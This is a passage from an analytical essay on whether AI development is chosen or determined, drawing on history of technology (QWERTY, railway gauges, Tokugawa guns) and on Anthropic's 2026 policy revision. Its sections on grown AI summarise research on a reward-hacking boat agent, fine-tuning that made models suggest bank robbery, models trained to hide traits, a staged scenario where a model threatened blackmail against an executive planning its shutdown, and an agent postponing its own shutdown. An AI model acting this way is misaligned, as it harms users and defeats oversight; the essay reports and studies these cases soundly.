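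Developers describe their work in similar terms. In an October 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "more akin to something grown than something made" (Clark, 2025). He said that developers set up the right initial conditions and get something too complex for them to have designed. He also called AI systems "true creatures", contrasting them with the shapes he feared in his dark bedroom as a child, which turned out to be things like a pile of clothes when he switched on the light. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures, and those who insist that it is just a tool want to turn the light off again.

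In 2016, Clark and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to steer a boat in a video game. The program was rewarded for its score, and it found a spot on the course where it could hit the same high-scoring barrel again and again. The boat kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race. Clark says there is no difference between that boat and a language model whose reward is only roughly related to being helpful.

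Nobody specified that the boat should go in circles, but anyone who knows that the developers rewarded points can see why it did. A constructivist could trace the circling to that decision as easily as Bijker and Law traced the collapse of the highway.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

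Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote three sets of answers with the help of GPT-4o: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, then asked every copy 44 questions from the earlier study, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers, counting those that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

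The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and the copies trained on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A different model, o3-mini, also became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained it only by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it any.

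To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One feature responded mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. When the model is trained to give bad car advice, strengthening a villain character reduces the training penalty, but it also makes the model more likely to give other harmful advice, such as recommending bank robbery.

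Later work partly supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates of about 17 to 35 per cent across several models and fields, but only rare misalignment after training on good answers. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in every model, though most features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

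Wang and colleagues deliberately trained the model on wrong answers, so their choice seems to be part of why it became misaligned. But nobody chose to make it suggest bank robbery, and the decision to train on bad car advice does not explain that suggestion without an account of what happened inside the model. An accident at OpenAI may be better evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody chose. The company had trained a version of GPT-4o for internal evaluations to answer every request, and it turned out to recommend suicide to users unprompted. The researchers had not known about this and think it was probably a side effect of the training.

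Unspecified behaviour also occurs outside small experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an account by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, of agents that acted outside their task in an OpenAI evaluation.

### What developers can read

The missing step between developers' choices and the outcome would matter much less if developers could work out a model's behaviour by examining its internals. At present they can do this only partly. Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

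In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an outsider can discover a trait that someone has hidden in a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Some versions learned their trait from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained all 56 not to admit to their trait when asked.

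The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each version at length and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did less well, and one meant to make the target more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

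The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the trait. The best tool succeeded in almost 87 per cent of runs for some versions trained on documents, but it helped little with versions trained on conversations.

These figures are hard to apply to real systems. The investigator was told that there was exactly one trait to find and had ten guesses, which makes the test easier than a real audit. But the investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. More importantly, Sheshadri and colleagues could check each guess because they had planted every trait, while a developer looking for traits that nobody planted has no answers to check against.

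### Drugs, bred animals and machines that take part

A constructivist could reply that developers specify more than the objection implies. They choose the data, the rewards and the release date, and some publish documents describing the behaviour they want, such as the one Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. A researcher can ask who wrote such a document and whose views were left out, as Klein and Kleinman asked who was missing from the negotiations over the fluorescent lamp. The answers would explain a good deal, including why one company's model refuses requests that another's accepts. But a constitution works more like school rules than a blueprint, because developers train the model towards it and then have to check how far they succeeded.

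People also commonly make things whose behaviour they did not specify. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out the main way it works until the 1970s. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Programmers often write software that does things they did not intend. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the researcher Martin Wattenberg compares a language model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

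The breeders who worked with the makers of California's mechanical harvester wanted tough tomatoes, but the tomatoes they bred were also less tasty, which presumably nobody wanted. A historian can explain the toughness by what the machine required, but also needs some plant biology to explain the poor taste. Bad car advice and bank robbery seem to be linked in a similar way, and a historian of AI would need results like those of Wang and colleagues to explain why. This weakens the third step of the objection, because constructivists could never explain artefacts by choices alone, and they can borrow from computer science as they already borrow from engineering.

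The comparison with software is less helpful. A programmer can usually trace a fault in an ordinary program to particular lines and learn who wrote them, but no particular line of code causes a model to output a suggestion to rob a bank.

Drugs and animals also differ from some AI systems in how they respond to testing. Aspirin doesn't act differently because the patient is in a clinical trial. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently during emissions tests, but because engineers had written software to make them do so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar difference that nobody programmed. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but its internal activity included patterns for "fake" and "fictional".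 When the researchers switched these patterns off, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

The scenario was contrived, Anthropic's summary does not give a rate, and switching patterns off may have had other effects. If the result is right, though, models differ from drugs in that even a developer's honestly chosen tests can give a misleading picture of them.

Akrich and other scholars who developed actor-network theory go further in their reply. They describe events as the work of networks of people and things, and count anything that makes a difference as a participant. Akrich criticises social constructivists for assuming that only people can be actors. In Abidjan, for example, customers could block some electricity meters by tapping them and use power without paying. The meters' weakness helps explain the company's lost revenue, along with the customers' behaviour.

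A model that does unexpected things poses no problem for scholars who already give meters a causal role. Several have applied the approach to AI. In *Reassembling Agency*, Lee proposes studying how scientists debate and arrange what counts as the work of people and what as the work of machines. Clark's "creatures" would be a good subject for such a study. Venturini argues that machines cannot become detached from their creators, because AI systems exist only with the support of human assistants. Timaite and Castelle, who work in a related sociological tradition, object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual system.

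A system's surroundings do matter. A software agent can postpone a shutdown scheduled on a calendar only if someone has let it edit that calendar. But suppose an administrator gives two models the same task and permissions, and only one postpones the shutdown. The surroundings are identical, so the explanation must lie partly in the models. Nor does a system's dependence on people guarantee that it will follow their direction, since a horse depends on its owner for food and can still bolt.

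Actor-network theory therefore avoids the objection. But because it counts a plug, a meter and a software agent all as participants, scholars still need another way to describe how the agent differs from the plug.

### Foresight, correction and responsibility

Even when nobody specified a behaviour, people may have been able to foresee it, may be able to correct it and may be responsible for it.

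Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, but researchers have since learned something about when to expect it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in a synthetic test, that misalignment spread more from tasks the model had already learned well than from tasks it found hard. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into good data and found that the villain feature became more active when as few as 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, although the usual test still showed no misalignment.

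This helps developers foresee a problem they already know about, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown problem is harder to foresee. They tried their method without the misalignment test, ranking features only by how much more active they became on the training data. The villain feature and three sarcastic ones were among the top 100, out of about 2.1 million. Someone reading the list might have become suspicious, but would not have known which features mattered.

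Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned copy, which they had trained on insecure code, on about 120 examples of secure code, and this removed almost all of the misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice left about 0.5 per cent. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour did not return fully to its original level, and the copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues claim only that this kind of misalignment is easy to reverse. A developer must also notice a problem before correcting it, and the *AuditBench* results suggest that noticing it may be harder.

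A company that releases a system it cannot fully predict is still responsible for taking that risk, just as the bank managers were responsible for relying on a credit-scoring model they could not explain. The company often imposes that risk on other people. Clark doesn't use the idea that AI is grown as an excuse. In the same speech, he says he feels "a lot of responsibility" for his own role and his company's, and he urges the public to force companies to publish what they know about misaligned systems.

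How to divide the responsibility is a different question. Akrich writes that technical objects carry a "geography of responsibilities". In the long dispute over the lighting kit, the manufacturers said that people had misused it, and the users' representatives said that it was badly designed. AI creates more opportunities for such disputes because more people can alter the system. If a customer fine-tunes a model on wrong car advice and it later tells someone to rob a bank, the customer chose the data and the developer chose to sell the fine-tuning service. In 2024 both could reasonably have said that they didn't expect this, but that excuse has been much weaker since researchers published the result.

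## Competition as a mechanism that narrows choice

A company that takes a risk with AI often says that a rival would have taken it anyway. Barnett and colleagues made a similar claim about countries that refuse to automate, and Kulveit and colleagues about everyone who resists competitive pressure. Such claims need an account of when competition is strong enough to override what people want. Allan Dafoe offered one, which he called military-economic adaptationism, in his 2015 article on determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*.

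The theory has three conditions:

- Groups compete intensely, in war or in trade, and go on competing for a long time.
- Technology makes new arrangements possible. An arrangement includes the organisation around a machine as well as the machine itself.
- Some of these arrangements give the groups that adopt them an advantage over the others.

Where all three conditions hold, the advantageous arrangements should become more common. Groups that have them conquer or outsell the rest, or the rest copy them. Nobody has to plan this, and everyone may dislike the result, because an arrangement can help a group win and still be unpleasant to live under. The theory implies that people have more freedom wherever one of the conditions fails.

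Leo Marx's complaint about abstractions hardly applies to Dafoe's theory, in which the actors are armies, firms and governments. Dafoe presents his theory as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a broader theory in which arrangements vary and some process determines which ones last. Constructivist theories are special cases too. In the bicycle example, cyclists also selected among designs, but they chose based on what they wanted from a bicycle.

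In vicarious selection, groups adapt to the pressure they expect before it defeats them. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War, for example, the Japanese scholar Fujita Tōko argued in 1845 that Japan should temporarily allow foreign trade so that it could modernise and avoid the same defeat. Vicarious selection is much faster than selection through conquest or bankruptcy, but it depends on a forecast that can be wrong.

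### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that firms using some practice make up 10 per cent of an economy and grow by 5 per cent a year, while all other firms grow by 3 per cent. After *t* years, the share of the economy that uses the practice is

10 × 1.05ᵗ / (10 × 1.05ᵗ + 90 × 1.03ᵗ).

After 50 years, the faster-growing firms' share of the economy is about 23 per cent, so an observer might reasonably conclude that the practice is optional. After 200 years, their share is about 84 per cent. No firm in the example switches its choice or goes bankrupt. The slower firms are about 370 times larger than when they started, but their share has fallen from nearly the whole economy to less than a sixth.

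The result depends heavily on the size of the gap in growth rates. If a tax cut the faster firms' growth to 4 per cent, their share after 200 years would be about 43 per cent instead of 84. The advantage must also last. If the practice helped for 50 years and then hurt by as much for another 50, its share would return to 10 per cent. This is why Dafoe's first condition requires prolonged competition, which is demanding because few practices stay profitable for two centuries.

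The historian Thomas Misa noticed that writers who treat machines as the main cause of change usually describe whole societies over long periods, while writers who find choice and accident usually describe one firm, workshop or invention. One could take this as a criticism of the determinists, because individual decisions are not visible at that scale and machines therefore seem to have caused everything.

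Dafoe thinks both groups may be right, and uses traffic as an analogy. Someone following a single car sees a driver choosing a lane, a speed and a route, while someone watching the whole city sees jams form at the same junctions every weekday, whoever is driving. The growth example shows how technology could follow the same pattern. Each firm is free to choose its practice, but the total still moves in one direction.

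The analogy also allows a less determinist reading, because a council may be able to alter a pattern of traffic jams that no driver can. Jams are regular because of where the roads go and what it costs to drive on them, and a city can change both. London, for example, has charged drivers to enter its centre since 2003.

### Guns in Japan and power stations in Britain

Dafoe's example of weak competition is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century until 1867. In the sixteenth century, Japanese lords had fought one another with large numbers of guns. According to the familiar story in Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the Japanese then stopped using guns for more than two centuries and went back to the sword. They could do this because the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. When American warships arrived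 in 1853, military competition returned and Japan adopted modern guns.

Historians of Japan reject much of this story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) reports that they dismissed Perrin's claim that the country became almost free of guns, because the archives contradict it. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. After the shogunate crushed an uprising in 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels, and his successor gave them back the following year. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell 2009) argues that for much of the period people saw village guns as farm implements, for scaring or killing animals that damaged crops. Guns clearly became weapons again only from the 1840s, when villagers grew afraid of armed outlaws.

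Part of Perrin's account holds up. Gun-making did decline, and flintlocks, which the Japanese had known about since 1643, never replaced the older matchlocks. The scholar Alexander Astroth, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), argues that the shogunate deliberately put an end to the making and improvement of guns, and that peace alone had not made them irrelevant. "Put an end to" seems too strong, since about twenty gunsmiths were still working in the city of Sakai in 1715, though that was down from 82 at the peak.

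The corrected history still fits Dafoe's theory but supports a more modest claim. Without rivals to fear, the Japanese could stop improving guns and restrict their use, though they did not abandon them. Enomoto describes an informal agreement under which lords and villagers did not shoot at each other. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals.

Competition was weak for political reasons. The shoguns had won a civil war, and they kept the peace by limiting the lords' weapons and holding their wives and heirs in the capital. In 1610 they threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto adds that villagers had less need to carry weapons once they could leave serious security matters to their lords. Dafoe's theory takes the amount of competition as given, and a reader could easily forget that somebody may have set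 it.

Dafoe's other case is British electricity, which the historian Thomas Hughes had studied. Before 1914 many small companies and town councils supplied Britain's power, and they guarded their independence. Greater London had about 65 suppliers using ten different frequencies, which made their systems hard to connect. People in the industry knew that larger, linked systems would be cheaper to run, but this commercial advantage did not lead suppliers to link up. Military competition quickly did so in the First World War, when munitions factories needed far more power and the government pressed suppliers to link their stations.

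That is good evidence that war can override a local preference, but weaker evidence for a fixed path, because Britain built its national grid only after an Act of Parliament in 1926, eight years after the fighting stopped. A defender could say that politicians had learned from one war and were preparing for another, or that they feared German and American industry. Both are possible, but if vicarious selection can be interpreted this loosely, it could explain almost any reform.

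Dafoe himself warns that selection stories are flexible enough to explain anything. As with Mechanize's claims, the remedy is to judge how advantageous an arrangement is before looking at whether it spread. Dafoe also accepts that the mechanism is stronger in some settings than in others. Regulated markets are the most open to social control, because a regulator can forbid the advantageous practice or make it unprofitable.

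### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 is a useful test of the theory because the company published its reasons. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

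Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors. The promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. But if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither promise applies.

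Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, which is true of the unconditional pledge. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, identifies the main justification for the change as a collective action problem, in which every party would gain if all of them held back, but one that holds back alone is worse off. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

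The policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. The revision is therefore a clear case of vicarious selection. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected a rival to overtake it if it paused, although this had not yet happened.

AI fits some of Dafoe's conditions more clearly than others. Leading AI developers compete intensely, and AI makes new arrangements possible, including companies in which AI systems do much of the research. It is less clear that the competition has been prolonged, since these companies have been selling large language models for only a few years. But selection can work quickly when growth rates differ a lot. If the firms using some practice doubled in size every year while the others grew by 50 per cent, their share of the market would rise from 10 per cent to half in less than eight years.

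The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that weaker safeguards give a company an advantage. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) says it put its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons into effect alone, in May 2025, "at reasonable costs". It has since raised $65 billion from investors, so those safeguards do not seem to have driven it out of the market. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one, which would be hard to explain if restraint always put a company at a disadvantage.

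These examples don't settle how much competition narrows choice, because filtering dangerous questions sets a company back far less than stopping work on the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for weeks in the summer of 2026, but a year-long pause might be harder.

Companies can also be wrong about what competition requires. Uber's engineers disabled their car's emergency brake in response to the competitive pressure they expected, and this harmed the business they were trying to protect. After the fatal crash, Uber suspended its tests, and in 2020 it sold the self-driving unit.

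Anthropic gave reasons for the revision besides competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security against theft by states as "currently not possible". A company without rivals would have had this last problem too, but it could have stopped and waited for a solution, whereas a company with rivals risks falling behind if it waits.

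Identifiable people made this decision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had been pushing for the change, takes "significant responsibility" for it. The post adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. Under the policy's own rules, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. These people could have kept the old pledge and accepted the risk of falling behind. They may have been right not to, if a weaker Anthropic would have made the world less safe, but defending the decision on those grounds assumes that they had a choice.

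Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If each developer relaxes its policy because it expects the others to, each will soon have evidence that it was right. Anthropic's promise to match competitors who can show strong safeguards is meant to counter this by giving careful rivals some assurance that it will not undercut them. The assurance is limited because Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors.

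### Which rules legislators can change

Legislatures and courts make the rules under which companies compete. These rules determine who pays when a product injures someone, what a firm must tell its investors, and who owns what a machine produces. If a law requires every developer to run the same safety test, running it puts a careful developer at no disadvantage against rivals under the same law. In the growth example, such a law would shrink the gap between 5 and 3 per cent, but it would stop the shift only if it closed the gap completely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest practical obstacle to such domestic rules is that regulators lack resources and competence.

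Governments have begun to require leading AI developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act as examples. A developer covered by these laws can no longer gain an edge by not publishing a framework. But delaying a model requires a much greater sacrifice than publishing a framework, and developers still face competitive pressure not to delay.

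Competition law increases the pressure. In the United States and Europe, it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and developers might worry that a joint promise to delay their models would count as one. A legislature could remove that worry by exempting safety agreements.

Other parts of the competition depend on physical facts that no legislature can change. A program can read a thousand loan applications in the time a person reads one. A law can still require a person to read them, and then every bank pays for the slower method, but banks have a reason to look for ways around the law as long as the difference in speed exists.

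Rivalry between states is the hardest form of competition to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries have no legitimate authority above them that could impose common rules. They would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, find technical ways to check that others were complying, and have the political means to punish those who were not. The Tokugawa shoguns could restrict the lords' weapons because they had already defeated the lords, but no government has that kind of power over both the United States and China.

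This weakness also affects domestic law. A rule that binds every American developer may close the gap between them, but they all still face Chinese companies that it does not bind. Anthropic says that the policy environment has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety has made little headway at the federal level. Legislators who fear losing to another country may therefore leave rules unchanged even when they have the power to change them. They too are acting on a forecast, which they could test by, for instance, estimating how much a proposed safeguard would slow their own companies.

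## Path dependence and lock-in

In Dafoe's theory, competition narrows people's choices because some arrangements beat others. Earlier choices can also narrow them, even when no option is better than the rest. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, which are sometimes accidental. It can lead to lock-in, where leaving an established technology costs more than any single adopter will pay. Neither idea assumes that technology develops according to an internal logic.

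The economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first drivers use both sides. Once enough drivers happen to use the same side, everyone else has a strong reason to join them. An event as minor as a dog running into the road might determine which side that is, and afterwards no driver can benefit from changing sides alone.

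### Arthur's two technologies

Arthur first set out a model of this in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each permanently adopts whichever technology benefits them more. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and an observer can't tell which type will come next. Each technology becomes more beneficial as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

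Take an adopter who prefers B. Let *a* be what A would pay this person if nobody else had adopted it, *b* the same for B, and *s* the amount that each earlier adopter adds. If n(A) people have adopted A and n(B) have adopted B, the newcomer chooses A when

*a* + *s* × n(A) > *b* + *s* × n(B), which is the same as n(A) − n(B) > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

If *b* − *a* is 10 and *s* is 2, the threshold is 5, so even people who prefer B choose A once A leads by 6. Suppose those who prefer A are a mirror image of those who prefer B. Until one technology leads by 6, everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one, like a running score of heads against tails. After that, everyone chooses the leader, and its lead can only grow.

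T(*d*) is the expected number of further adopters before lock-in when A's lead is *d*. The next adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so T(*d*) = 1 + ½T(*d* + 1) + ½T(*d* − 1), and T is zero at leads of 6 and −6. The solution is T(*d*) = 36 − *d*². If the technologies start level, lock-in therefore takes 36 adopters on average, but one time in 32 the first six adopters all have the same preference and lock-in happens after just those six.

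An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the whole market and can work out each technology's odds, but cannot predict which will win. If the people who prefer A preferred it by 20 instead of 10, B would need a lead of 11 to win them over, and A would win about 65 per cent of the time.

Arthur concludes that small taxes or subsidies cannot undo lock-in. In the example, a small tax or subsidy could have undone it early on. When A's lead first reaches 6, a person who prefers B gains only 2 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 3 for B would make that person choose B. Twenty adopters later, the lead is 26 and the subsidy would have to exceed 42.

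The model depends on payoffs that keep rising as more people adopt a technology. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. Where adoption raises costs in this way, new adopters turn to whichever technology is less widely used, so both competing technologies survive. Both can also survive if the benefits of experience eventually run out.

In the version with two types of adopter, neither technology is better for everybody. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters are alike and the worse technology wins. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would be better for everyone after the first thirty adoptions, but nobody wants to be its first user and get only 4. After ninety people have adopted A, the next adopter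 gets 19, but would have got 31 from B if the first ninety had chosen it.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made path dependence famous through the example of the standard typewriter keyboard. The keyboard's designer had arranged the letters partly to prevent jams in an early machine that soon went out of use. By David's account, typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on this keyboard before any other. Offices bought the machines typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard offices had. August Dvorak's rival keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, gained only a small following, although David repeated a claim that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

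The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked that claim in 1990. They showed that it rested on dubious experiments, and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, too little to repay retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, then divided path dependence into three degrees:

- In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life.
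- In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- In the third degree, people fail to reach a better outcome that they knew about and could have reached.

They count the trouble of organising a change as a cost, so if persuading everyone to switch would cost more than the switch is worth, they consider it efficient not to switch. They think avoidable errors are rare because people can profit from preventing them. In Arthur's second example, for instance, B's owner could sell it below cost to the first thirty adopters and raise the price later. Puffert reports that they knew of no proven case of third-degree path dependence.

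In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied that this reasoning is circular, since it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because somebody would make money by correcting the failure. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, a sceptic, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards. David answered that the most profitable choice for one company, given what everyone else uses, is not necessarily the best choice for all of them together.

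The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on the keyboard itself. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is only about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. But Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's point about the typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that manufacturers did so.

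Efficiency is the wrong test for the question of control. David's 1999 paper says a claim of path dependence must show two things. First, several distinct paths were open, each stable once people had taken it. Second, nobody chose the result collectively, or whoever did choose it gave little weight to the consequences that matter now. A keyboard could meet both conditions and still be the best available.

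### Railways, coal wagons and reactors

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better example than the keyboard because the facts are less disputed. George Stephenson, the English engineer who built many of the first modern railways, used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that Stephenson's gauge is now standard on more than half of the world's railways, although many engineers would choose a broader one if they could start again.

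None of Stephenson's track is still in use, but his gauge is, because railways almost never replace all their track and trains together. New track and trains therefore have to fit the equipment already in use. A new line also benefits from using the same gauge as its neighbours.

Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle lacked an example of people who settled on a different design and kept it. Railways provide several, since Spain, India and the countries of the former Russian Empire have all used non-standard gauges for more than a century. These cases show that people can choose some features of a technology even if the technology itself was inevitable. Barnett and colleagues could rightly reply that all these countries got railways, and the width of the track matters much less than the railway itself.

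Countries have also reversed their early choices. North American railway companies widely used six track gauges in the 1870s, but they converged on one soon after long-distance traffic grew. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its broad gauge in 1892. But Spain has kept the gauge of most of its track because converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

British coal wagons show how laws can keep a bad arrangement in place. In 1915 Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages", and they were still running in the 1940s. According to Peter Scott's research, as described by Puffert, larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of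 the old wagons had gone. The government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

This looks like the kind of avoidable error that Liebowitz and Margolis thought nobody had found. Puffert is more cautious, because Scott did not ask whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble. Either way, Parliament had the power to change an outcome that no railway company could.

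Nuclear power is a harder case to judge. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate although other designs were better. The US Navy had developed them for submarines, so they had a long lead when a civilian market appeared, and the American government was in a hurry to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology. Each new plant then gave engineers more experience with the design. Cowan's earlier simulations of this kind of process, in his dissertation *Backing the Wrong Horse*, suggested that the more people learn from using a technology, the sooner the market locks in and the more likely it is to lock in an inferior one.

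The Navy's decision was deliberate but was about submarines, so it fits David's second condition well. The claim that light water was inferior is weaker, because the other designs never received the same amount of development. Britain came closest to testing it, building gas-cooled reactors for decades before choosing a light-water design for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Light water could have been the better design from the start, or the rest of the world could have had so much experience with it by then that other designs couldn't catch up.

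### Technological momentum

Arthur's adopters care only about the returns they get from a technology. The historian Thomas Hughes, whose work on British electricity supplied one of Dafoe's cases, studied people whose jobs and reputations depended on a technology. He used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of a large technical system to keep growing in the direction it has already taken. He counted companies, engineers, laws and training courses as part of the system, along with the machines.

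Hughes thought that a system is most open to choice when it is young. Its founders are still looking for money and customers, so investors, town councils and legislators can strongly influence its design. As it grows, more people acquire skills, debts and careers that depend on it, along with the money and political connections to defend it.

One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it built large plants to make ammonia, which was needed for explosives, by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. After the war the company wanted to keep the plants and its high-pressure chemists busy, so it used the same methods to make methanol and later to make petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the petrol could not compete, and in 1933 the Nazi government agreed with IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, to guarantee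 a price for it. Winner would call this reverse adaptation, since the company was looking for purposes that its equipment could serve.

Managers directed a great deal in the BASF story, and a historian can say which managers and why, which counts against Ellul's claim that nobody directs technique. Hughes also treated momentum as a matter of degree, and thought that enough outside pressure could overcome it. For decades American car makers built large cars that used a lot of fuel, until the oil crisis of 1973 and new pollution laws made them change. On this view, constructivists are mostly right about young systems, but determinism becomes partly right as a system ages.

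The persistence that Hughes called "momentum" takes constant work by people who want the system to continue. The word can mislead because it suggests a moving object, which keeps going unless something stops it. A railway or a chemical plant stops as soon as people stop paying for it.

### How hard it is to leave AI

An organisation that uses AI could find it hard to leave a particular model or computing provider, or to go back to having people do the work. The evidence differs a good deal among these three cases.

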